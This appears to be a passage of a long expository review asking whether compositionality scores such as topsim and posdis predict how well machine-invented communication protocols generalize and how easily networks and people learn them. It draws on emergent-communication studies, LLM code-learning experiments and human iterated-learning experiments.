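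| Units in hidden layer | Accuracy, random test | Accuracy, harder test | Average variation | Topsim | Posdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 800 | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Larger networks developed more variable protocols with lower topsim and posdis, but they did no worse on either test. Network size correlated at 0.67 to 0.69 with the four kinds of variation, −0.63 with topsim and −0.71 with posdis, but had no significant correlation with accuracy on the harder test. Pooling the three sizes could therefore hide a link that exists among networks of the same size, or produce a misleading one.

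For the smallest networks, Conklin and Smith also tracked the relation between regularity and generalization during training. Early on, more regular protocols generalized clearly better, but this link weakened as the protocols became regular enough for the task. This may also explain why the studies conflict, since Chaabouni and colleagues looked only at pairs that had mastered their training inputs. Perhaps a protocol needs a certain amount of regularity, and more adds little benefit. However, none of the protocols came close to full regularity, so the experiment doesn't show what happens there.

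The claim that the protocols are compositional has weaker support. Conklin and Smith treat good generalization as the sign of a compositional system, reasoning that a purely arbitrary code would give no way to handle new meanings. Good generalization does rule out a holistic code, but not a tangled code with a regular rule, such as those Korbak and colleagues wrote. Because Conklin and Smith define compositionality by generalization, their study can't provide independent evidence that one leads to the other.

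Conklin and Smith examine the small-network protocol with the freest word order more directly. Verbs mostly affected the start of the message, subjects the middle and objects the end, although individual words often departed from the pattern. This protocol had a topsim of 0.28 and a posdis of 0.26. A patient reader might find out where to look for the subject, but would then have to learn several spellings for many words.

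### What success between networks says about a reader

A receiver network has advantages over a person reading the same messages. The receiver in the main experiment of Chaabouni and colleagues had 500 hidden units and could go through thousands of examples repeatedly. It could learn symbol meanings that depended on the preceding symbols, across a vocabulary of 100. Its success on new messages is therefore poor evidence that a person could read them.

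For the same reason, a score that is only weakly linked to generalization could still help predict how well people understand a protocol. The protocols with a posdis of 0.70 and 0.05 both generalized almost perfectly, but only the first had symbols that were informative by themselves. People would probably find the first easier to understand. If so, posdis reflects a difference that matters to them, and generalization accuracy does not.

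The strong correlation that Cheng and colleagues found also doesn't show whether people can understand the protocols. Topsim could predict which pairs generalized best even if people couldn't read any of the 30 protocols. The mixed results do undermine the indirect argument that a high score means good generalization, and that good generalization means a code people can extend to new cases.

Generalization accuracy also depends on both the sender producing a suitable message for a new combination and the receiver understanding it. A person who only reads messages can leave the sender's task to the network, but a person who writes them has to guess what the network would have written. The accuracy of two networks communicating with each other doesn't measure how hard that guess would be.

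## Whether the scores predict how fast neural networks learn a protocol

The second benefit researchers expect from a compositional protocol is that it can be learned faster. They usually measure this by freezing a sender, pairing it with a new, untrained receiver and recording how quickly the receiver's accuracy rises. A person learning a machine-invented protocol is in a similar position, since the networks have already settled on the code. The scores predict learning speed better than they predict generalization, at least when the new receiver has to recover the same attributes used to compute the score.

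The scores might predict learning speed partly because an orderly code contains fewer facts to learn. With two attributes of 31 values each, a code with one symbol per value has 62 symbol meanings to learn, and each message gives practice with two of them. A holistic code for the same inputs has 961 separate messages to memorize.

### Orderly codes and shuffled ones

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, taught new receiver networks hand-made codes for 32 objects, which came in eight colours and four shapes. One code used the first symbol for colour and the second for shape, so its topsim was 1. For comparison, they made 100 codes that assigned the same messages to the objects at random, with an average topsim of 0.13. The receivers had to pick the described object out of five, and they learned the first code much faster than the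 random ones.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, got the same result with several codes whose topsim ranged from 0.21 to 1. They taught both new senders and new receivers, and both learned the more structured codes faster. They also noticed that a sender learning a low-topsim code went through a phase in which its messages were more orderly than the ones it was copying. Cheng and colleagues later looked for this phase in their own experiments and did not find it.

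Li and Bowling's second experiment is more informative because the networks invented the codes themselves, whereas perfect and shuffled codes are extreme cases. They trained one sender with 50 receivers in succession, replacing the receiver every 6,000 training steps, and another sender with a single receiver for the same total time. Both kinds of sender reached a success rate of about 97%. When the receiver was replaced, average topsim rose to 0.59 and the codes became easier to teach as training went on, whereas with a single receiver topsim fell to 0.51 and the codes became harder to teach.

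This fits the idea that orderly codes are easier to learn, but replacing receivers may also have changed the codes in other ways. Li and Bowling had expected a mixed group of old and new receivers to work even better, but topsim stayed at about 0.56 when they replaced ten receivers one at a time. It reached 0.59 only when they replaced all ten at once. They suspect the sudden disruption matters because it makes the sender try more varied messages.

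### Protocols that networks invented

Chaabouni and colleagues directly tested the link between the scores and learning speed on finished protocols. They froze senders from their largest world, with 100 values per attribute, and trained three new receivers on each protocol. They measured learning speed as the area under the training accuracy curve, which is larger the earlier a receiver becomes accurate.

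Two of the three receiver types were recurrent networks, which read a message one symbol at a time. The third was a feed-forward network, which takes in the whole message at once. The table gives the rank correlations with learning speed for three-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 100.

| New receiver | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 500 units (as in the original pairs) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
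| Recurrent, 50 units | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Feed-forward, 500 units | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The scores also predicted how well the new receivers handled held-out combinations, with correlations of about 0.8 for the largest receiver. They had failed to predict this for the original pairs, possibly because the networks in those pairs had adapted to each other, whereas a new receiver has to use messages that were not adapted to it.

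The analysis included only protocols whose original pairs got at least 80% of held-out combinations right, so the correlations don't simply reflect the difference between working protocols and broken ones. They also don't show whether the scores predict learning speed for protocols that generalize badly, which a researcher may well have to deal with.

Message length made a large difference. The next table is for a vocabulary of 50 and the receiver with 500 recurrent units.

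| Symbols per message | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.49 | not significant | 0.33 |

For the small recurrent receiver, no score correlated significantly with learning speed when messages were 12 symbols long, with either vocabulary. Spare symbols may make the scores less accurate as messages grow. The feed-forward network did not follow this pattern. The correlation between its learning speed and topsim was 0.35 on one of the shortest channels and 0.87 with six-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 50.

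The weakest of these correlations are less certain than they look. Chaabouni and colleagues report correlations as low as 0.27 as significant at the 1% level. With one data point for each of the 30 protocols, a correlation would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant at that level, so they apparently treated the three receivers that learned the same protocol as independent. The strong correlations would still be significant with one data point per protocol.

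Cheng and colleagues measured learning by imitation. New senders learned to copy the messages of a trained sender, and new receivers learned to copy a trained receiver's answers. Some of the learners saw the right output after each attempt (supervised learning), while others got only a reward for the parts they had right (reinforcement learning). These are the correlations between the scores of 30 protocols and the speed of imitation:

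| Learner | Topsim | Bosdis | Posdis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, supervised | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Receiver, supervised | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Sender, rewarded | 0.45 | 0.71 | −0.10 |
| Receiver, rewarded | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The topsim of these protocols varied little, so the result doesn't depend on extreme cases. In every row, the accuracy of the original pairs predicted speed less well than topsim did, so topsim probably wasn't just a proxy for how well the pairs had trained. Posdis predicted almost nothing for these protocols, which described six attributes in ten symbols, although it had matched topsim exactly in the three-symbol setting of Chaabouni and colleagues. Its good record with short messages was therefore a poor reason to choose it here.

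Cheng and colleagues also had one new sender imitate several trained senders at once. Under supervised learning, the new sender learned a roughly even mixture of their codes, but under reinforcement learning it mostly adopted the code with the highest topsim. They think this happened because that code was the easiest to learn.

### A code that sends a difference and a sum

In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni challenge the idea that compositional codes are easier to learn in themselves. They replaced the sender with a fixed rule, which let them choose the code, and trained only receivers. Each input had two attributes, *i*₁ and *i*₂, with 31 values each. The compositional code used the first symbol for *i*₁ and the second for *i*₂. The entangled code sent the difference and the sum:

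*m*₁ = (*i*₁ − *i*₂) mod 31

*m*₂ = (*i*₁ + *i*₂) mod 31

"Mod 31" means the numbers wrap around, as on a clock with 31 hours. If *i*₁ is 3 and *i*₂ is 5, the difference is −2, which wraps around to 29, and the sum is 8, so the message is (29, 8).

Each symbol alone carries 0 bits about either attribute. Suppose a reader sees only that *m*₁ is 29. If *i*₁ is 0, then *i*₂ must be 2; if *i*₁ is 1, then *i*₂ must be 3; and so on, modulo 31. Each of the 31 possible values of *i*₁ goes with exactly one value of *i*₂, so all 31 values of each attribute remain equally likely. The same argument works for *m*₂, so posdis is 0.

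Together the symbols identify the input exactly. Adding them cancels *i*₂, and subtracting them cancels *i*₁:

*m*₁ + *m*₂ = 2*i*₁ (mod 31)

*m*₂ − *m*₁ = 2*i*₂ (mod 31)

Multiplying by 16 undoes the doubling, because 2 × 16 = 32, which wraps around to 1. For the message (29, 8), the sum is 37, and 16 × 37 = 592, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 31. The difference is 8 − 29 = −21, and 16 × −21 = −336, which wraps around to 5. This works because 31 is odd. On a clock with an even number of hours, two different inputs would share each message.

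The entangled code also scores low on the other measures. Its topsim over all 961 inputs is about −0.07, compared with 1 for the compositional code, because changing one attribute always changes both symbols, as in the entangled code of Korbak and colleagues. Bosdis is 0 for both codes because each code uses the same 31 symbols in both positions.

The receivers were LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. Kharitonov and Baroni gave them three tasks. The first was to recover *i*₁ and *i*₂. The second was to output two other linear combinations of the attributes, again modulo 31. The third was to output the difference and the sum, which are the two symbols of the entangled code. The researchers trained 20 receivers for each combination of code and task, and held out a fifth of the inputs for testing. The table shows how many epochs (passes through the training data) the receivers needed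 to reach perfect training accuracy, and how accurate they then were on the held-out inputs.

| Task | Epochs, compositional code | Epochs, entangled code | Held-out accuracy, compositional code | Held-out accuracy, entangled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the attributes | 5.3 | 20.1 | 97% | 8% |
| Other linear combinations | 30.0 | 26.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Output the difference and sum | 20.1 | 5.5 | 6% | 97% |

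On the first task, networks learned the compositional code almost four times as fast as the other code, in line with Li and Bowling's result. Kharitonov and Baroni found no significant difference on the second task, and on the third the networks learned the other code faster. GRUs, a different type of recurrent network, showed the same pattern with larger gaps. They took 5.6 epochs to learn the compositional code and 37.2 to learn the other on the first task, compared with 57.4 and 5.7 on the third.

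In both fast cases, the receiver only has to learn which output goes with which symbol. In the slow cases, it has to combine the symbols by clock arithmetic. The low held-out accuracy in the slow cases suggests that receivers mostly memorized their training messages and never found the rule, even though it is short.

### Points on a rotated grid

In a second experiment, Kharitonov and Baroni used a task on which a compositional and an entangled code turned out to be equally easy. The inputs were points inside a circle, and the receiver had to output their horizontal and vertical coordinates, *x* and *y*. One code sent the two coordinates, rounded to a grid with 100 steps in each direction. The other code first rotated the plane by 45 degrees, so that its two symbols stood for

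*u* = (*x* − *y*)/√2 and *v* = (*x* + *y*)/√2.

Each symbol in the rotated code depended equally on both coordinates, but receivers learned the original and rotated codes at nearly the same speed and made similar errors on new points. The last layer of a typical network computes weighted sums, so it can learn a rotated version of the coordinates as easily as the original ones.

Apart from scaling, *u* and *v* are the same difference and sum as in the clock-arithmetic code. Mixing two attributes in one symbol therefore doesn't always slow a network's learning. It did when the values were 31 separate categories and the arithmetic wrapped around, but not when the values were positions on a line and nearby values required nearby answers.

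### Code, task and learner

These results are compatible with the favourable ones. Li and Bowling, Chaabouni and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues set tasks in which the receiver had to identify an object from its attributes, and they calculated the scores from the same attributes. Kharitonov and Baroni separated the task from the attributes used to calculate the scores. A compositionality score depends only on the code and the researcher's list of attributes, but how easy a code is to learn also depends on the task and the learner.

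Calculating posdis from the difference and the sum instead of *i*₁ and *i*₂ partly fixes the mismatch. The entangled code then scores 1 and the compositional code scores 0, which correctly predicts the speeds on the third task. A score may therefore be a reasonable guide to learning speed if its attributes are the things the learner has to work out. It would still mispredict the speeds on the rotated grid, where the codes' scores differ although they are learned equally fast.

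Kharitonov and Baroni go further and suggest that researchers might give up compositionality as a goal and aim directly for fast learning, transmission and generalization, since the emphasis on compositionality may come from a "human-centric bias". Both also worked on the study by Chaabouni and colleagues, which recommends encouraging compositionality because it makes codes easier for new agents to learn.

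The third task is arguably artificial, since someone reading a message about an object usually wants to know its colour and shape, and hardly anyone needs the sum of the numbers assigned to them. The compositional code did clearly better on ordinary attributes. A human-centric bias is also not a fault if people will be reading the messages. But the advice to measure the wanted property directly still applies, and measuring intelligibility directly means testing people.

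The reply is also weaker when there is no agreed list of attributes. A robot may need a message that specifies where to move, and a person looking at a photograph may care about something the researcher never labelled.

### Teaching a protocol for a different task

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues measured learning directly, using photographs. Their measure, ease and transfer learning (ETL), records how fast and how well new receivers learn to use a frozen sender's messages for a task other than the original game. Some of these tasks, such as picking the right photograph from a larger set or redrawing it, need no list of attributes. Others use labels, such as the identity of the person in the picture.

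They applied it to protocols about faces from pairs that had trained with between 16 and 1,024 candidate photographs.

| Candidates in the original game | Picking out the photograph | Naming the person | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56% | 16% | 0.32 |
| 64 | 67% | 23% | 0.29 |
| 256 | 77% | 34% | 0.31 |
| 1,024 | 84% | 44% | 0.30 |

The middle columns show the accuracy that new receivers reached. It rose steadily with the number of candidates, while topsim showed no trend. In this experiment, topsim did not predict how useful a protocol would be to a new network. ETL also correlated at more than 0.90 with the original pairs' accuracy on new photographs, but part of that correlation must come from the training conditions, because harder games improved both.

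ETL reflects how much information the messages contain more than how they are organized. A network with enough training could do well with a code that no person could break down into meaningful parts. The redrawn faces at least show some of what a message conveys. They matched the originals fairly well in gender, make-up and hair colour, but not in smiles.

*Emergent Communication for Rules Reasoning* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied ETL to messages about abstract rules. Senders looked at rows of panels from a visual puzzle, worked out rules such as "the number of shapes increases", and described them so that a receiver could choose the missing panel. New receivers then learned the messages for versions of the puzzle with a different range of values. They learned about as fast as receivers given an ideal code that named each rule directly, and did better than receivers given randomly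 assigned messages.

Topsim was only about 0.1 when Guo and colleagues compared messages with the contents of the panels, but much higher when they compared messages with the rules. Anyone who calculated it from the panels would have expected the code to be hard to learn. As with the clock-arithmetic code, topsim is informative only if messages are compared with what the receiver needs to know.

### Language models as new learners

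Large language models can learn a code from examples in their prompt, without any change to the network. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models treat a fictional alien patient. One model could see the symptoms and the other had the treatment instructions. Every character they sent used up time. Between rounds they could discuss how to communicate, and they developed terse codes such as "@L12gA", which describes a tone to be played for 12 seconds.

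After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the observing model with a newcomer. It could see the messages and actions from up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. On average, newcomers did better the more rounds they saw, but results varied widely between codes. One pair of GPT 5.4 models succeeded 85% of the time when it continued unchanged and 97% with a newcomer, while for one pair of Claude Opus 4.7 models the rate dropped from 94% to 55%. A code's resemblance to English did not explain how well newcomers could use it.

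Stengel-Eskin and colleagues looked at which expressions newcomers asked about, but did not compare compositionality scores with the newcomers' success. Newcomers asked less often about expressions made of meaningful parts, such as "12s" for 12 seconds, than about indivisible ones, such as "P4". This was true in 30 of the 37 protocols in which they asked any such questions. Seeing more of the earlier rounds reduced questions about compositional expressions but not about indivisible ones.

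Composition therefore seems to help language models too, but "12s" is a common abbreviation, and a model trained on human text could interpret it without learning anything about the new code. A fairer test would use parts that are equally unfamiliar.

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* helps explain why some codes need fewer examples. Two different models had to build a code together, and their only feedback was whether the receiver had picked the right object. In the first game, each object was a string of four letters, and the message was long enough to give each letter its own block of three symbols. The receiver could therefore learn the blocks for four letters from one correct round. The models developed a shared code that also worked for new objects.

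In the second game, the messages were one symbol too short for separate blocks. One systematic solution was to treat the object as a three-digit number in base 6 and write it in binary. In one successful code, the letters *kbq* stood for the digits 3, 5 and 4, which make 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142. Knowing that 142 means *kbq* doesn't reveal the meaning of any single symbol, so the receiver has to find the whole rule.

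The models stayed near chance in this game until the researchers penalized senders for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory and optimized the sender's prompt before the receiver's. Even then, only some runs succeeded. The second game also had more candidates, and the models had to invent each code as well as learn it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the codes.

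How well a network learns a protocol also depends on how capable the network is. Llama 3.3 70B, which never developed its own code in the alien-patient game, could partly learn codes that stronger models had invented, but did far worse than the stronger newcomers. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger language models get better at learning "impossible" languages, which are human texts altered by rules that no human language follows, such as placing a grammatical marker by counting words. If the same holds for machine-invented protocols, the most capable models will learn orderly and disorderly codes with similar ease, and their learning speed will be less useful for predicting which codes people would find hard.

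## How people learn languages that differ in measured structure

The best evidence for the scores comes from experiments on people, who learn highly structured languages faster and more accurately than unstructured ones, at least when other people made those languages.

### Languages that passed from learner to learner

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, asked people to learn an "alien" language for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. The participants formed four chains of ten people. The first learner in each chain studied random labels of two to four syllables. Each learner saw the labels for about half the pictures, then typed a label for each of the 27, and these answers became the language for the next person. The participants did not know that they were learning from someone else's answers.

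The researchers scored structure in nearly the same way as topsim, but they divided each edit distance by the length of the longer label and used an ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of a rank correlation. They then compared the result, *r*, with the correlations for 1,000 shuffled versions of the language:

*z* = (*r* − average of the shuffled correlations) / standard deviation of the shuffled correlations

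A high *z* means the match between labels and pictures is very unlikely to be due to chance. It does not correspond to a particular topsim value, because *z* also depends on the number of pictures.

Between the first and last generations, *z* rose by an average of 5.6. The average difference between one person's labels and the next person's fell by 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Towards the end of some chains, people reproduced every label perfectly, including those for pictures they had not seen in training.

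They could do this partly because the languages had lost most of their words. The chains began with 27 different labels and ended with two to five. In one language, *tuge* meant anything that moved horizontally, *poi* meant anything that spiralled, and bouncing objects had different labels for different shapes.

A language like this can score well even if its words have no meaningful parts. Three equally different words, one for each kind of motion, would give a correlation of 0.53 before any comparison with shuffled versions. People could learn such a code quickly, but they couldn't use it to specify color or shape.

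In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues blocked this shortcut by showing the next learner only one picture for any label that applied to several. The final languages kept 12 to 23 different labels, and they still became more structured (*z* rose by 6.8) and easier to reproduce (the error fell by 0.43). In one chain, each label had a part for colour, a part for shape and a part for motion, with one exception.

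These chains don't show how much of the improvement in learning was due to structure, because the number of words and other features of the languages changed at the same time. Raviv and colleagues also cite a chain experiment by Aleksandrs Berdicevskis in which languages became more compositional without becoming easier to reproduce.

### A world without ready-made attributes

Kirby and colleagues decided in advance that their pictures would differ in shape, colour and motion. In *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open-Ended, Continuous World*, Carr, Smith and colleagues (2017) instead used random triangles from about six quadrillion possibilities. A separate group of people rated how different the two triangles in a pair looked, and the researchers used these ratings as the distances between meanings. Their structure score therefore reflects similarities that people perceive,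 unlike a topsim score based on a network's internal representations.

In the first experiment, people simply learned labels and passed them on. One chain ended with the same word, *mika*, for every triangle. The other three each ended with six or seven words, which grouped similar triangles together and gave high structure scores.

Carr and colleagues then checked whether the words had meaningful parts. They kept each group of triangles together and shuffled only the words between groups. If similar words stood for similar groups, a real language would score higher than its shuffled versions. Most languages did not, so their high scores came from the grouping alone.

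The same check would be useful for machine-invented protocols in which many inputs share a message, such as the two-symbol protocol in Lazaridou and colleagues' concept game. Grouping could account for part of such a protocol's topsim, even if no symbol has a meaning of its own.

In a second experiment, people could not use any label more than three times in the answers passed to the next learner. The languages kept more words, but meaningful parts still did not develop. In a third, each generation was a pair of people who used the language to pick out triangles from sets of six. Meaningful parts appeared in two of the four chains. In one language, *piku* at the end of a word usually indicated a small or fairly thin triangle, and the three thinnest triangles were all *pikupiku*.

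These patterns had many exceptions, and many participants could not explain how their language worked. The best pair identified 46 of 96 triangles, compared with 16 expected from guessing. People can therefore make many mistakes with a language that has statistically reliable structure, at least on a task this hard.

### Ten languages and a hundred learners

Raviv and colleagues tested the effect of structure more directly by teaching ten finished languages to 100 new people. They chose the languages from 144 that groups of four or eight people had created in an earlier communication game, taking two from each fifth of the 0-to-1 range of structure scores. All the learners were native Dutch speakers.

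The structure score was again a Pearson correlation between distances, but without the comparison with shuffled languages. The distance between two scenes was the angle between their directions of motion divided by 180 degrees, plus 1 if their shapes differed. In *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, the preprint of their study of networks, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) list the ten scores as 0.07, 0.09, 0.25, 0.35, 0.58, 0.59, 0.69, 0.79, 0.84 and 0.85.

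Related scenes had unrelated labels in the least structured languages. The most structured languages used one part of the label for the shape and another for its direction of motion, as in *fest-ii* and *fest-ui* for the same shape moving in two directions.

The planned analysis counted how many labels people typed exactly right in the memory test. As expected, they did best on the most structured languages, but they did worst on partly structured ones, with the fitted curve lowest at a structure score of 0.36. The second measure, the similarity between the typed label and the correct one, was lowest at 0.18 and then rose more and more steeply.

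The published coefficients are based on rescaled structure scores, so they are hard to interpret directly. The table shows approximate figures converted back to the original scale. The middle column assumes a learner who would get half the labels exactly right in the language with a structure score of 0.07.

| Structure score | Labels exactly right | Gain in similarity to the correct label, compared with a score of 0.07 |
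|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 50% | – |
| 0.36 | 28% | 0.01 |
| 0.59 | 42% | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 85% | 0.25 |

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.25 is substantial. The curve for exact answers is symmetrical around a structure score of 0.36, so a language would have to score above about 0.65 for people to recall it better than the almost unstructured one. On the similarity measure, any structure score above about 0.29 would be enough.

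Raviv and colleagues did not expect the dip at middle levels of structure, and they offer a tentative explanation. People who learn an unstructured language may soon stop looking for rules and memorize the words. In a partly structured language, some rules work, so people may keep looking for others that do not exist. However, two earlier experiments on sound cues to word classes had found that partial regularity helped.

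Structure also helped people choose the right scene for a label. It made them improve faster at typing over the three training blocks, but not at choosing scenes.

For new scenes, the benefit of structure grew steadily across the whole range. From the lowest-scoring language to the highest, the fitted lines rise by the following amounts, on scales from 0 to 1:

- The extent to which a learner's new labels followed the same pattern as their labels for familiar scenes rose by about 0.40.
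- The similarity between the labels that different people gave the same new scene rose by about 0.58.

The second figure suggests that people who had learned a structured language separately could understand each other's new labels. But the experiment did not test this directly, because nobody had to read those labels. Raviv and colleagues also warn that their measure of generalization is a first attempt.

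Ten learners per language give a good estimate of how hard each language was, but there were only ten languages. The statistical models allowed for differences between people and between scenes, but not for a language being easy or hard for reasons other than its structure and the size of the group that made it. The results for the middle of the range depend on four languages, with none between 0.35 and 0.58. An oddity in one or two of them could have caused the dip or exaggerated it.

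Those four languages were also the only ones in which some scenes shared a label. This probably does not explain the dip, because having fewer labels to remember should have made the languages easier to learn. The advantage of the most structured languages is more certain than the dip because it appeared in every measure.

### Networks that learned the same languages

Galke and colleagues taught the same ten languages to two kinds of network. They trained 1,000 small recurrent networks from scratch, 100 for each language, on tasks modelled on those in the human experiment. They also gave GPT-3.5, an older large language model, all 23 labelled scenes in a prompt and had it complete the label for one more.

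People got 33.3% of the familiar labels wrong, compared with 13.9% for the recurrent networks after 100 rounds of training and 7.4% for GPT-3.5. When a language had more structure, all three kinds of learner made errors that were closer to the right labels and labeled new scenes more systematically. The table gives examples for new scenes.

| Structure of the language | Person | Recurrent network | GPT-3.5 |
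|---|---|---|---|
| Low | *kokoke* | *seefe* | *tik-tik* |
| Medium | *powi* | *powu-u-u* | *powee* |
| Medium-high | *fas-huif* | *fas-huif* | *fas-huif* |
| High | *nif-k* | *nif-kks* | *nif-k* |

The recurrent networks' labels for new scenes had an average similarity to people's labels of 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1, at a typical point in training. An increase of one standard deviation in structure (about 0.28 points) raised this similarity by 0.13, and the effect grew during training.

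The match does not show that networks and people learn in the same way. A highly structured language leaves few sensible ways to label a new scene, so any learner that has found the language's parts will choose much the same label. Galke and colleagues similarly suggest that less structured languages leave learners with several equally likely ways to generalize.

Networks and people differed more in how they learned familiar labels. After 40 rounds, an increase of one standard deviation in structure raised the similarity between a network's labels and the correct ones by 0.094, close to the increase of about 0.09 for people in the memory test. After 100 rounds the effect was only 0.005, because the networks had learned nearly all the labels in every language, including the irregular ones.

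Early in training, the networks also often did better on languages with low-to-medium or medium structure, but people typed fewer exact labels in partly structured languages than in unstructured ones. Galke and colleagues think shared labels gave the networks less to learn at first.

The networks had an easier task in one respect, because they received each scene as six numbers, four for the shape and two for the direction. People watched a moving shape with its own blue pattern and had to notice that the pattern did not matter.

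### From human-made languages to machine-invented ones

These experiments support the idea that a high structure score predicts easy learning, at least among languages that people made. To see why the relationship might not hold elsewhere, suppose that how well people learn a code depends on its score and on how easily they can notice its patterns:

learning = *a* × score + *b* × noticeability + other influences

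If the other influences are unrelated to the score, a researcher who measures only the score and the learning will find a slope of

*a* + *b* × cov(score, noticeability) / var(score)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and var is the variance. Take *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8, with everything in standard deviations. If score and noticeability correlate at 0.9, the slope is 0.82 and the score looks like an excellent predictor. If they are unrelated, the slope is only 0.1, and with a correlation of −0.2 it becomes slightly negative. The people and the way they learn are the same in all three cases, and only the collection of codes is different.

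There is good reason to expect that human-made languages with higher scores have more noticeable structure. People put the structure there, and they can only reuse a pattern they have picked up, consciously or not. Learners also filter languages that pass from person to person. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes how a change persists only to the extent that later learners can learn it.

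Human memory shapes strings even when they have no meaning. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, had people recall sequences, and what each person recalled became the training material for the next. The sequences gradually developed statistical properties like those of language, which the researchers attribute to people remembering sequences in chunks.

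People also favour some kinds of order over others. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) reviews experiments in which English-speaking adults and children preferred "harmonic" word orders, which are consistent from one kind of phrase to another. Speakers of languages with inconsistent orders showed the same preference. Topsim does not measure this kind of consistency.

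Networks do not have the same limits as people. Conklin notes that researchers see limited human memory as one of the forces that make languages regular. Gilberti and colleagues found that recurrent receivers took similar times to learn side-by-side and interleaved codes, and conclude that these receivers have no built-in preference for joining units end to end. A sender and receiver could therefore settle on a regular code with interleaved units, which would score well but might be hard for people to understand.

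The choice of attributes differs too. In the first experiment of Kirby and colleagues, all four languages eventually stopped distinguishing colour but tended to keep distinctions of shape and motion. People who named triangles mostly encoded shape and size and ignored position and rotation. The structure score of Raviv and colleagues covers only shape and direction, which their participants could easily see. Networks may have to describe six attributes, or may sort photographs by features that people do not see.

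The labels in these experiments also suited human readers. Participants in the study by Raviv and colleagues could use 15 letters and a hyphen, and their languages include words such as *smut* and *muif*, which a Dutch speaker can say aloud. The researchers chose languages with fairly short words that were easy to tell apart. In the triangle experiments, the word *kiki* arose independently in several chains for thin or small triangles, consistent with people's well-known tendency to associate such sounds with pointed shapes. There is no reason for messages that networks build from 100 arbitrary symbols to be pronounceable or to suggest their meanings, and these properties do not affect topsim.

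Some of the benefit of structure should still carry over, because anyone who discovers the rule behind a regular code has fewer facts to memorize.

Even if the human results applied to machines unchanged, they would help little in choosing among typical trained protocols. The 30 protocols that Cheng and colleagues studied had topsim scores between 0.26 and 0.43. On the curves from Raviv and colleagues' experiment with 100 learners, moving from the bottom of that range to the top would raise the similarity of people's labels to the correct ones by about 0.03 and leave the number of exact answers almost unchanged. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because Raviv and colleagues used a different correlation, different distances and different meanings. But the clearest benefits in their experiment appeared at scores of about 0.7 and above, which few trained protocols reach.

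## An experiment that taught people codes with high and low scores

In languages that people made, a high structure score and an easily noticed pattern tend to go together. Hugh Perkins separated the two by designing codes that follow strict rules but differ in how easily people can see those rules. Perkins predicted in *A Framework for Measuring Compositional Inductive Bias* (2021) that scrambling a code's letters would hide its structure from people but make little difference to a network, and that moving whole words around would do the opposite. A later version of the paper tested this on people.

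### Five codes from the same words

All the codes start from one word per colour and one per shape. Perkins used the abbreviations *red*, *grn* (green), *cir* (circle) and *tri* (triangle). The altered messages in the table follow Perkins's rules, but the particular shuffle and word orders are examples.

| Code | Red circle | Red triangle | Green circle | Green triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | *redcir* | *redtri* | *grncir* | *grntri* |
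| PERM | *ircdre* | *rrtdie* | *igcnrr* | *rgtnir* |
| ROT | *rvyaiz* | *rvyriq* | *gxkmul* | *gxkduc* |
| SHUFDET | *redcir* | *redtri* | *cirgrn* | *trigrn* |

PERM rearranges the letters of every message in the same way. Here it takes the fifth, first, fourth, third, sixth and second letters, in that order, so the code for a red object always has *r*, *d* and *e* in positions two, four and six. To write the code for a new red object, a person can copy those three letters from the code for any other red object and the remaining three from the code for another object of the same shape.

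ROT replaces each letter with a running total. With the letters numbered from *a* = 0 to *z* = 25, *redcir* becomes 17, 4, 3, 2, 8, 17. The running totals are 17, 21, 24, 26, 34 and 51, which wrap around at 26 to give 17, 21, 24, 0, 8, 25, or *rvyaiz*. Each colour is always encoded the same way, but *cir* becomes *aiz* after red and *mul* after green. Someone who knows the rule can undo it by counting the steps from each letter to the next.

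The fourth altered code, PROJ, multiplies each message by a table of random weights and turns the result back into letters. In effect, each colour and each shape adds points to every possible letter in every position, and if the numbers are converted to letters in the usual way, the letter with the most points is used. Suppose that in the first position red adds 3 points to *k* and 1 to *m*, green adds 0 and 2, circle adds 1 and 2, and triangle adds 0 and 4. The red circle then gets *k*, by 4 points to 3, and the other three objects get *m*. The letter *k* doesn't stand for red or for circle, even though the same weights apply to every message.

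SHUFDET keeps the words whole, but their order depends on the value of the first attribute. In the example, red comes before the shape and green comes after it.

### How the scores rate them

Perkins calculated the scores on large versions of the codes, with five attributes of ten values each, and published the results as charts. Only concatenation and PERM scored as compositional. In the early version of the paper, Perkins already noted that topsim and TRE both gave SHUFDET very low scores, and suggested that this might be a fault in the measures.

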